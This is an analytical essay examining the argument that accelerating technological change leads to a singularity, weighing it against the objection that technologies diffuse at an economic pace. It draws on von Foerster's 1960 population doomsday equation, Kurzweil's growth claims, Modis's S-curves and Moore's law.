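# The Singularity Argument from Accelerating Change, and the Objection That Technologies Spread at an Economic Pace

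## The argument and the objection

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when change comes too fast for human affairs to continue as we know them. One argument for expecting a singularity, based only on the speed of change, is that technology advances faster every decade while people and institutions can adjust only at a limited pace, so they will eventually fall behind for good. The usual reply, from economists and historians of technology, is that an invention has very little effect on a society until many people use it, and the speed at which its use spreads may have little to do with the speed of invention.

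The argument from accelerating change has four premises:

1. The rate of invention is rising.
2. It will go on rising.
3. Inventions change society about as fast as inventors make them.
4. People and institutions can adapt only so fast.

If all four hold, social change speeds up with invention until people can no longer adapt to it, and that point is the singularity.

Premise 1 is true only if, on some fair way of counting inventions, they come more often now than they used to. Continued improvement is not enough, since a country that produced ten comparable inventions every year would improve indefinitely without its rate of invention rising. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the rate of progress doubles roughly every decade. If it does, a century's worth of progress at the starting rate would take about thirty years. Kurzweil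 says twenty-five, because he thinks the doubling time is itself getting shorter.

Premise 2 is that the trend will continue. Any one method of improvement eventually runs out, so a new method has to replace each old one. The trend only has to last until it reaches the limit in premise 4. If it stalled before then, the world would change quickly, but people could still live in it.

Those who rely on premise 3 seem to argue for it less than for the other premises. It holds only if the gap between an invention and its wide use is short, or at least does not grow as inventions multiply. Kurzweil begins from the common expectation of "continuous tech progress and the social repercussions that follow" and disputes only how fast the progress will come. He assumes the repercussions will follow promptly.

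Premise 4 sets a limit on human adjustment, and the argument works only if technology does not raise that limit. Kurzweil agrees that there is a point where humans cannot think fast enough to keep up: "With regard to unenhanced humans, clearly so." But he expects people to merge with their machines, which would raise the limit.

### Where the idea comes from

The historian Henry Adams extrapolated a similar curve in the 1900s, but the word "singularity" comes from an obituary. In *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He describes the conversation in one sentence of a long memoir and gives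 neither its date nor the reasoning, so the passage is weak evidence for anything except that the two men talked about the idea.

But the sentence pairs technology with the way people live. When Kurzweil quotes it, he replaces "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis, and premise 3 is about those changes.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the word. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece he wrote for the magazine Omni in January 1983, predicting that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" once we create intelligences greater than our own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He attached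 the word to a different argument from von Neumann's, and he recognized the difference. Von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

Kurzweil partly returned to defining the Singularity by the speed of change. In his 2001 definition, it is technological change so rapid and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He adds that growth rates stay finite throughout, and that what breaks is our ability to follow. But his account also relies on superhuman minds, with a thousand scientists each thinking a thousand times faster than people do today. The clearest statement of the version based on speed alone may be a line from a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction: the singularity will come when change is so quick that "the effort to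 keep up with the change will overwhelm us".

### Two other ideas with the same name

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence, distinguished accelerating change from two other schools of thought that people had confused with it under the word "singularity".

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a feedback loop in software from loops in chip technology and chip production. It predicts that the software loop would have the shortest delays, because it needs only newly trained models, and the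 chip production loop the longest, because it needs new factories.

The other is the claim that nobody can predict what lies beyond a certain point, because you would have to be as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky's example is that anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could play chess as well as it did.

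Each of these can be true while the others are false. Human invention might keep accelerating for centuries without producing a machine that improves itself. Invention might also slow for decades before such a machine arrives. A superhuman mind that emerged gradually in a slow-moving economy would still be hard to predict. People could foresee exactly which changes were coming and be unable to keep up with them. Kurzweil holds that we can make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity, which Vinge's picture of an opaque wall across the future seems to rule out.

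Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that careful accounts of the singularity all combine acceleration, a sharp break and superintelligence. But Eden's survey includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no break, because the next step need not be more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones. Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of the three ideas support one another but the bold forms conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends the steady improvement of computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of minds smarter than ours, claims to foresee what those minds will do and assumes that they will not speed anything up.

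This confusion persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity"; two months earlier Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its foothills. The journalist Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, noted that such leaders use the same vocabulary to describe different positions. In October Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave his reason more plainly in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*. He pointed to AI systems that work at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own, and told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers to expect significant and rapid change. His evidence is about invention but his forecast is about the world at large, so the argument needs something like premise 3 to connect them.

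### From invention to use

Economists, following Joseph Schumpeter, divide the path from discovery to widespread use into invention, innovation and diffusion. In the case of the microwave oven, the invention is an engineer's finding that radio waves from a radar set will heat food. The innovation comes when a manufacturer turns that effect into an oven that a family can afford, plug in and trust. During diffusion, families buy the ovens and learn which dishes come out well, and food companies start to sell meals for them. Nobody's dinner changes on the day of the invention, and hardly anybody's changes on the day the first oven goes on sale.

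A technology's penetration is the share of possible users who have adopted it. For the oven, it is the share of households that own one. Penetration often follows an S-curve over time. It rises slowly while only a few keen buyers adopt the technology, climbs steeply as prices fall and people see it in their neighbours' kitchens, and levels off when nearly everyone who wants one has it. Penetration doesn't measure how much people use what they own. A household that only reheats coffee counts the same as one that cooks every night, so depth of use has to be measured too.

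One of Kurzweil's examples shows how much this matters, although he uses it to argue that steady doubling takes people by surprise. In two years of the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and the effect was conspicuous. The network already existed in the 1980s, but it had few users.

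### The objection

People who raise the diffusion objection deny premise 3, that society must change as fast as new technology is invented. They can accept that the rate of invention is rising and will keep rising, and even that people adapt slowly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, take this position on AI. They expect its impacts to be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". As they point out, a disappointing new model is therefore not evidence for their view, nor would a breakthrough be evidence against it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, lists what slows each stage. The gap between what a method can do in a test and what a product does reliably slows the move from invention to innovation. Learning curves, safety requirements, and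 the time it takes to change organisations, laws and norms slow diffusion. Narayanan adds that researchers' tendency to herd slows invention, but the objection does not depend on this.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that without superhuman minds we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On that view, ordinary progress, however fast, would not bring about a singularity. He also offered slight evidence that ideas were spreading faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

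A delay alone does not defeat the argument, though people who raise the objection do not always notice this. If every invention took exactly thirty years to come into common use, people in 2060 would live through the inventions of 2030, people in 2061 would live through those of 2031, and social change would follow the same accelerating curve as invention, thirty years late. The argument also survives if each invention spreads slowly but independently of the rest, because many partial adoptions would overlap and their sum would still accelerate.

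The objection depends on inventions competing for the same limited resources. A household has one budget, and a firm can reorganise itself only so often. If new methods have to wait for the same money and attention, doubling the number of inventions mainly lengthens the queue. So the historical question is whether each technology takes a fixed time to spread, however many others there are, or has to wait in a queue, and whether any queue moves faster than it used to.

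A shared limit of this kind is closely related to premise 4. In the argument from accelerating change, slow adaptation breaks down under the strain. The objectors think it keeps the strain down, because people who cannot keep up with a new tool mostly carry on without it. That reply is weakest where a technology, such as a weapon or a rival firm's machinery, affects people who never chose to use it.

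Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits that matter lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, think evidence can settle little of this dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they divide the main writers on both sides into two camps. "Transformationalists" believe that continued AI development will change society profoundly, and "skeptics" doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions. Strong skeptics think such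 forecasts are worthless or a distraction. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, declined to look more than ten years ahead.

In Fisher and Severini's reading, the camps seldom disagree about technical facts and mostly disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a stretch of history a forecast may use, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini's best example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used in his book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how soon the curve will flatten. S-curves are not a reliable guide either. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but adoption in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

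This diagnosis is based on reading texts, not on a survey or a test, and it fits some premises better than others. Whether invention will keep accelerating (premise 2) may well depend on one's picture of history. Premise 3 is easier to test, because one can count how many people used the telephone, the car or a chatbot in each year. Fisher and Severini somewhat blur this difference, because their three futures treat the creation and diffusion of innovations as a single process that speeds up or slows down as a whole, while the diffusion objection depends on separating the two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to do so. They say this view counts as sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

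## Whether accelerating growth leads to a singular date

A quantity can grow faster and faster forever without becoming infinite. Whether it reaches infinity depends on how its growth rate changes as it gets bigger, and two curves can look alike on a graph even though only one of them reaches infinity.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage:

dx/dt = kx

Here x is the growing quantity, t is time and k is the constant rate. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The quantity takes roughly 0.69/k to double, whatever its size. At 7 per cent a year it doubles about every ten years, so it is about a thousand times bigger after a century and a million times bigger after two. But it is finite on every date.

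In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to size:

dx/dt = kx²

The easiest way to solve this equation is to follow 1/x instead of x. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by the same amount, k, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, T, and when 1/x is zero, x is infinite. So

x = C/(T − t), with C = 1/k.

Each doubling takes half the time that remains. If T is a century away, the first doubling takes fifty years, the next twenty-five, the next twelve and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. Like the square, any power of x above 1, even x^1.01, leads to infinity at a finite date, though the date may be very distant.

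Exponential growth does not lead to a singular date. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that steady exponential growth makes no moment different from any other. On a graph, the curve always seems to turn sharply upwards near the right-hand edge, but if you extend the graph by fifty years, the apparent turn moves with the edge.

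The difference between hyperbolic and exponential growth matters for the argument from accelerating change. If change grows hyperbolically, how fast people can adapt hardly matters, because the rate of change passes every finite limit before a finite date T. If it grows exponentially, the date when people can no longer keep up depends on the rate they can cope with. Suppose the rate of change doubles every decade. People who can cope with eight times today's rate will reach their limit in thirty years, and those who can cope with eight thousand times today's rate will reach it in about a hundred and thirty.

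Kurzweil proposes growth that is faster than exponential. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth because the rate of growth also grows exponentially. A double exponential eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but, like them, is finite at every date, as Kurzweil concedes.

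His three doubling times don't show that the curve is a double exponential. If you assign each one to the middle of its period, taking the last period as 1966 to 2001, the doubling time shrinks by about a year every 25 years, and a straight line through the three points reaches zero around 2010. A doubling time that shrinks linearly to zero is hyperbolic growth, so the same figures would also support a forecast of infinitely fast computers around 2010.

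### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science* that November, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the world's population would reach infinity.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought it "not absurd" to assume that births minus deaths per head would rise as the human population grew. The usual view is that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and their numbers level off in an S-curve. But people can communicate and form coalitions. In the language of game theory, this turns a contest of all against all into a contest between one large team and nature, and a bigger team may be more capable.

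They took the growth rate per head to be a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants for the data to settle. When k is exactly 1, this is the hyperbolic equation above. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others, and found the best fit:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of this curve, and the fitted k of 0.99 was almost exactly the hyperbolic value. The date of 13 November 2026 comes from the fitted value of 2026.87, since 13 November is 87 per cent of the way through the year. It was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko treats the choice of day as a joke. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

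Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that, with the formula and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They stressed that they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation in time, but over that interval the population had to go from under three billion to infinity. Running the formula backwards, they found that a population of one, a solitary "Adam", would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They cheerfully reported this as an example of what happens when the assumptions stop making sense.

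The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. At first, in the 1970s and 1980s, the formula was closer to the truth than most demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987 *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is on Stuart Umpleby's online list of follow-ups. The table below compares the formula's value in the middle of each year with the United Nations estimates in TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026).

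| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The formula gives about 62 trillion people one day before the date when it reaches infinity, or one for every two square metres of land. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." On the predicted date, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to the UN estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

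### Why population growth stopped being hyperbolic

The actual population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, but growth had stopped following the formula much earlier. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate has to keep rising. BZH.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026) reported that the world's growth rate peaked in 1963 at more than 2 per cent a year and had dropped below 1 per cent by 2020. The formula implies about 1.6 per cent for 1963 and about 15 per cent for 2020. Its rate was too low in the 1960s and too high later, and these errors partly cancelled for some thirty years, so a forecaster who looked only at the total population would have thought the formula still worked.

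In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster got the analysis right just as it stopped being true. The demographer Dean Spears adds that the formula was based on a mistaken view of what caused the boom. Population was rising mainly because fewer children died, and death rates can't keep falling at the same pace forever. Then families chose to have fewer children. The average number per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, according to dpa-AFX.

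This is close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady by halving the birth rate and cutting the average family to just over two children. Their proposals included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Some governments did use force. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) mentions compulsory sterilisation in South Asia and China's one-child policy, which lasted until 2015. But coercion in a few countries can't explain a decline this broad. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute found a long-term fall in fertility in 219 of the 236 countries they examined, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026).

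Yakovenko's paper re-examines population growth from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/N, where N is the population, against time, because a hyperbola then appears as a straight line heading for zero. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, tripling roughly every three thousand years. It then grew faster until about 1700, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Growth sped up around 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. The new line would have reached zero in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. After 2000, 1/N curved away from the line.

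These results undermine the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's data, a forecaster in the 1690s who extended the curve would have expected it to reach infinity in 3130, more than a thousand years after von Foerster's date. The projection shifted to von Foerster's date only because people started doing something new.

Yakovenko also suggests a reason why the hyperbola had to end. The growth time is one divided by the growth rate. On a hyperbola it equals the number of years left before T, so it was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago. Yakovenko argues that because people live for several decades, a population's growth time can't shrink much below a human lifespan. He compares this with turbulence, where patterns that repeat across scales break down at the smallest one. His fitted curve has a minimum growth time of 64 years.

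This is a good argument that acceleration had to stop, but it doesn't explain why growth slowed, and the fit has the timing wrong. His curve puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at about 1.6 per cent a year, but the real peak was higher and came 35 years earlier.

He also uses the curve to predict a new date, 2030, when the population peaks at 8.23 billion before falling to about 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's estimate of the current population is already higher than that peak, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the American Enterprise Institute researchers expect about 9 billion around 2056. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two later than he predicts.

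Population growth and technological progress may have been parts of the same process. A self-described "very speculative" essay on SSC Podcast (2019) treats von Foerster's equation as a simple model of invention, in which more people have more ideas, and better methods feed more people, who have more ideas still. While this loop lasted, the world economy also doubled in ever shorter times, on a trend that would have reached infinity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960, extra wealth stopped producing extra children, and economic growth settled at a roughly steady rate. On this account, falling birth rates prevented a singularity that was otherwise on the way.

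The essay then argues that AI could restart the loop. Tractors replaced farm workers but could not invent anything, whereas money spent on AI systems that do research would produce more inventions, which would bring in more money. This argument is more useful than a fitted curve because it proposes a mechanism. But the loop would accelerate only if no part of it still depended on something slow, as the old loop depended on parents having children.

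### Twenty thousand years of progress

People also fitted curves to technology long before computers. Henry Adams set out the law of acceleration in a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, now available as Standard Ebooks' *A Law of Acceleration*. He measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against ocean steamers. He began with the 30,000 horsepower that carried a passenger across the Atlantic in 1905, halved it every ten years, and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

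For earlier centuries he had no such figures, so he guessed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century. He said the choice mattered little once one accepted that there was acceleration. He also proposed that the force acting on the human mind is squared from one century to the next, and said that any other formula would do as well. From the doublings he concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that another generation of such acceleration would require "a new social mind".

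Repeated doubling is exponential and repeated squaring is double exponential, and neither reaches infinity on any date. But Fisher and Severini recount that by 1909 Adams had extended his law to thought and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That prediction therefore needed some further assumption. World coal output never came close to the thousandfold rise that ten more doublings would have produced by 2000.

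Kurzweil's best-known figure has the same ten-year doubling in it. He expects the twenty-first century to bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000. To get this number, let the rate double every decade and credit each decade with the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts as ten years at twice the old rate, the second as ten years at four times, and the tenth as ten years at 1,024 times:

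10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460

Kurzweil's total depends mostly on the doubling time he assumed. With a doubling every ten years, the total is 10,230 years of progress if each decade keeps the rate it starts with, and about 14,800 if the rate rises smoothly. A doubling time of twenty years would cut the smooth total to about 900. Kurzweil also believes that the doubling time is getting shorter, which would push the total above 20,000, so his headline number leaves out his own double exponential.

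*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculates that the 20,000-year figure implies growth of 7 per cent a year, so each decade contains about twice as much progress as the one before. If the latest decade's progress is 1, the earlier decades contain ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. The ten years from 1992 to 2002 would therefore have seen as much progress as the million years before them, which the post says can't be right on any reasonable definition of progress.

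Kurzweil can partly avoid this problem because he thinks the doubling time used to be longer, which makes the past count for more. He estimates that the whole twentieth century's progress would take about 25 years at the 2000 rate. If the rate doubled smoothly, the 1990s account for about seven of those years, a bit more than a quarter of the century's progress instead of half of all progress ever. That is easier to accept, but it still implies more progress in the 1990s than in the several decades that brought antibiotics, commercial aviation and most of the world's electrification.

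Some real quantities behave this way, so the arithmetic isn't absurd in itself. Yakovenko calculates that half of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide between 1700 and 2023 came after 1987, in the last 36 of those 323 years. Coal use in Adams's day must have come close to the ten-year pattern. Computing goes well beyond it, because if computing power doubles every year, each year's new capacity exceeds everything built before it.

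So Kurzweil's claim can hold if progress means how much machines burn or compute, but not if it means knowledge, understanding or well-being, as it does in the Princeton post. Nobody would trade farming, writing, clean water and vaccines for what the 1990s added to them. A count of important inventions falls between these cases, and whether it has doubled every decade depends on who draws up the list. But the argument from accelerating change is about how much people have to adapt to, and the measures that grow this fast are very poor guides to that. For example, a household whose new computer is a thousand times faster than its old one does not have to adapt a thousand times as much.

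### What a fitted curve can show about a date

In lessons from the 1960 forecast reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse argues that the way people build a model determines in advance what it can find. For example, von Foerster's equation goes to infinity for any positive k, so the 24 population estimates could only help set the date. An S-curve always levels off, so the data only help set the level at which it does. When Modis fitted one to internet adoption, he got a ceiling that was far too low.

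The margin of five and a half years in the 1960 paper has the same weakness. It measures how far the date could move if the population followed a curve of that kind, but it does not include the main risk, which was that the population would leave the curve.

Even if growth is assumed to be hyperbolic, more than one date fits the data. Johansen and Sornette, whose results Yakovenko reviews, fitted world population up to 2000 with hyperbolas that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three fits were decent, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version of the equation in which a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. Yakovenko rejects the later dates because the formula he uses for the slowdown can't then match the figures since 2000, but this is a reason to reject them only if that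 formula is right.

A good hyperbolic fit shows that a trend has to end, and roughly the latest date by which it must. No population can be infinite, so anyone who trusted the 1960 curve could have inferred that the feedback between population size and growth would fail within the next sixty-six years, but not how soon. The growth rate peaked about three years after the paper came out.

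## Whether the rate of invention is rising

World population stopped growing hyperbolically when one link in its feedback loop failed. Kurzweil's case for premises 1 and 2 also depends on a feedback loop, in which people use tools to make better tools. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and uses it to explain why invention speeds up and why no single dead end will stop it.

### The law of accelerating returns

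People use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next. The engineers who built the first electronic computers drew their circuits by hand, while engineers now design chips on computers. If better tools shorten the work of making still better ones, each generation of tools takes less time to develop than the last. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in biology, where the first steps took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged within a few hundred thousand. He treats technology as a faster continuation of evolution.

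Investment creates a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so it improves faster still. This is why Kurzweil expects the growth rate itself to increase.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes similar loops in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. Greater efficiency makes ideas easier to develop, test and pass on, and it frees people's time for research. He estimates that a letter carried for a month on horseback conveyed information at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph managed about 3 bits per second, and fibre-optic cables now carry billions. But a few inventions spread evenly over two centuries could have produced the same rise if each was a large enough improvement.

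Kurzweil calls each method of improvement a paradigm and says it follows an S-curve until its potential is exhausted. A paradigm shift, or change of basic approach, then starts a new curve. He counts five paradigms in computing: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines that broke wartime codes, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected the shrinking of transistors on integrated circuits to end by 2019 and a sixth method to take over. As Fisher and Severini describe the theory, each S-curve is steeper than the last, so the overall trend stays exponential.

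These loops could accelerate invention, but people tend to make the easy discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. If tools become twice as good while the remaining problems become twice as hard, the rate of invention stays the same. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is stronger.

Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade can be tested. In 2001 he wrote that paradigm shifts took "only a few years". If "a few" meant five and that time has halved every decade since, paradigm shifts should now come every nine or ten months, and every two days by 2100.

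### The milestone plot

Kurzweil's evidence that change has sped up over the whole of history is a plot in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Such a plot marks major turning points from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them is a tenfold change. On an ordinary chart fifteen metres wide, starting at the Big Bang, the last ten thousand years would take up about a hundredth of a millimetre. Logarithmic axes leave room for every period, and the points fall close to a straight line.

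Kurzweil took the data from Modis, who combined fifteen timelines by different people, which contained 302 events, and looked for clusters (*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis, 2012). This gave him 28 milestones, and he dated each one by averaging the dates in its cluster. The table lists some of them, with the share of the time between each milestone and 2000 that passed before the next one.

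| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Share of remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| First multicellular life | 1.0 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 55% |
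| Cars, radio, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Each milestone on Modis's list usually came about halfway between the previous one and the year 2000, which Modis chose as the present. Milestones spaced this way follow a hyperbola whose singular date is 2000. It is a strange coincidence that this date matches the chosen present, unless the list itself produces the pattern.

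A list of important events could appear to show acceleration because people remember recent events better. Suppose important events happened at a steady rate, but the chance of an event making the list was inversely proportional to its age, so that an event from 1,000 years ago was ten times less likely to appear than one from 100 years ago. The gaps between listed events would then grow in proportion to the events' age, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes even though the rate never changed. Modis raises this objection to his own data. Someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either of them was.

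There is also no agreed test of what counts as a milestone. Modis's list includes an asteroid collision, which is not an invention. It also counts modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as a single event. Counting them separately would give five milestones around 1900 and could suggest that invention has slowed down since. Some of Modis's sources were also weak. One was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class, one consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another had no dates, so he added them himself.

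The logarithmic scale adds to the problem. Modis found his clusters by sorting events into time buckets that get shorter towards the present, with the oldest covering billions of years and the newest only a few years. As long as people can name something important for every bucket, the clusters must get closer together towards the present. He then calculated how much change each milestone brought by assuming that all were equally important and dividing that importance by the time to the next milestone. By this calculation, the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy brought 2.7 times as much change as the steam engine and the political revolutions of its time, only because the next milestone came sooner.

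Some of the acceleration must be real. Archaeological evidence, which does not depend on anyone's memory, shows that stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, and invention was surely faster in 1900. But the singularity argument depends on invention still speeding up now, and the plot is least reliable for recent decades.

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that it implied a major invention about every week. Kurzweil replied by email that extending such a plot is not valid, because a logarithmic axis that measures time before the present cannot continue into the future. He had meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He wrote that forecasts should use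 an ordinary time axis, as he had done with the time that communication technologies took to reach mass use.

He is right about the axis, but his reply means that the plot does not support premise 2. The reply also does not quite answer Drum, who extended the line to 2005, not into the future. If inventions had kept accelerating as they do on the chart, there should have been many between the chart's last point and the book's publication.

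### Moore's law

Computing is much better documented than the history of the universe, and most people who believe in acceleration point to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that the regularity is partly a myth. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years and counted components on the most complex chips instead. By the 1980s people were quoting eighteen months, and in the 1990s they applied that figure to processing power and then to computing power per dollar.

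Tuomi found that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. If they had doubled every 18 months from the start, a processor in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million.

Kurzweil had already argued in 2001 that the number of transistors is too narrow a measure. He prefers the computing speed that a dollar buys, because it includes improvements in design as well as smaller parts. Tuomi also doubts that measure, because computing power depends on the task and the organisations that publish speed tests have revised them so often that old and new scores can't be compared. From 1971 to 1995, when a consistent rating existed, the number of instructions that Intel's processors could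 carry out per second took a little over three years to double.

Tuomi's figures still show enormous growth. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is about fourteen doublings, or one every two years on average. Moore predicted this rate in 1975. Similarly, Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* finds that transistor density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002. Tuomi's evidence counts more strongly against the idea that growth was speeding up, because his three doubling times get longer, while Kurzweil's law requires them to get shorter. Transistor counts did jump around 2000, but mostly because Intel started putting memory, which is much denser, on the same chip as the processor.

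A steady trend in chips does not prove that technology accelerates on its own. Mollick (2006) noted that people regard Moore's law as the best example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies set their production goals by it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann similarly argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the industry adopted the law as its road map and spent vast sums on meeting it. Other industries had no such plan, so he thought it a mistake to expect the same curve in biotechnology or brain science.

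### One large S-curve

Modis's case against Kurzweil starts from the equation for an S-curve, which is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ it is almost identical to an exponential. Modis calculated that the two differ by 15 per cent only when the S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. So by the time anyone can tell them apart, the quantity has only about a sevenfold rise left. He thinks this is too little for a singularity. Before that point, a good exponential fit tells you almost nothing about whether a ceiling exists.

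Modis and Kurzweil agree that each small S-curve flattens. Modis argues that a sequence of small curves forms a large one, which also flattens. According to Modis, Kurzweil expects the large curve to flatten only long after the Singularity.

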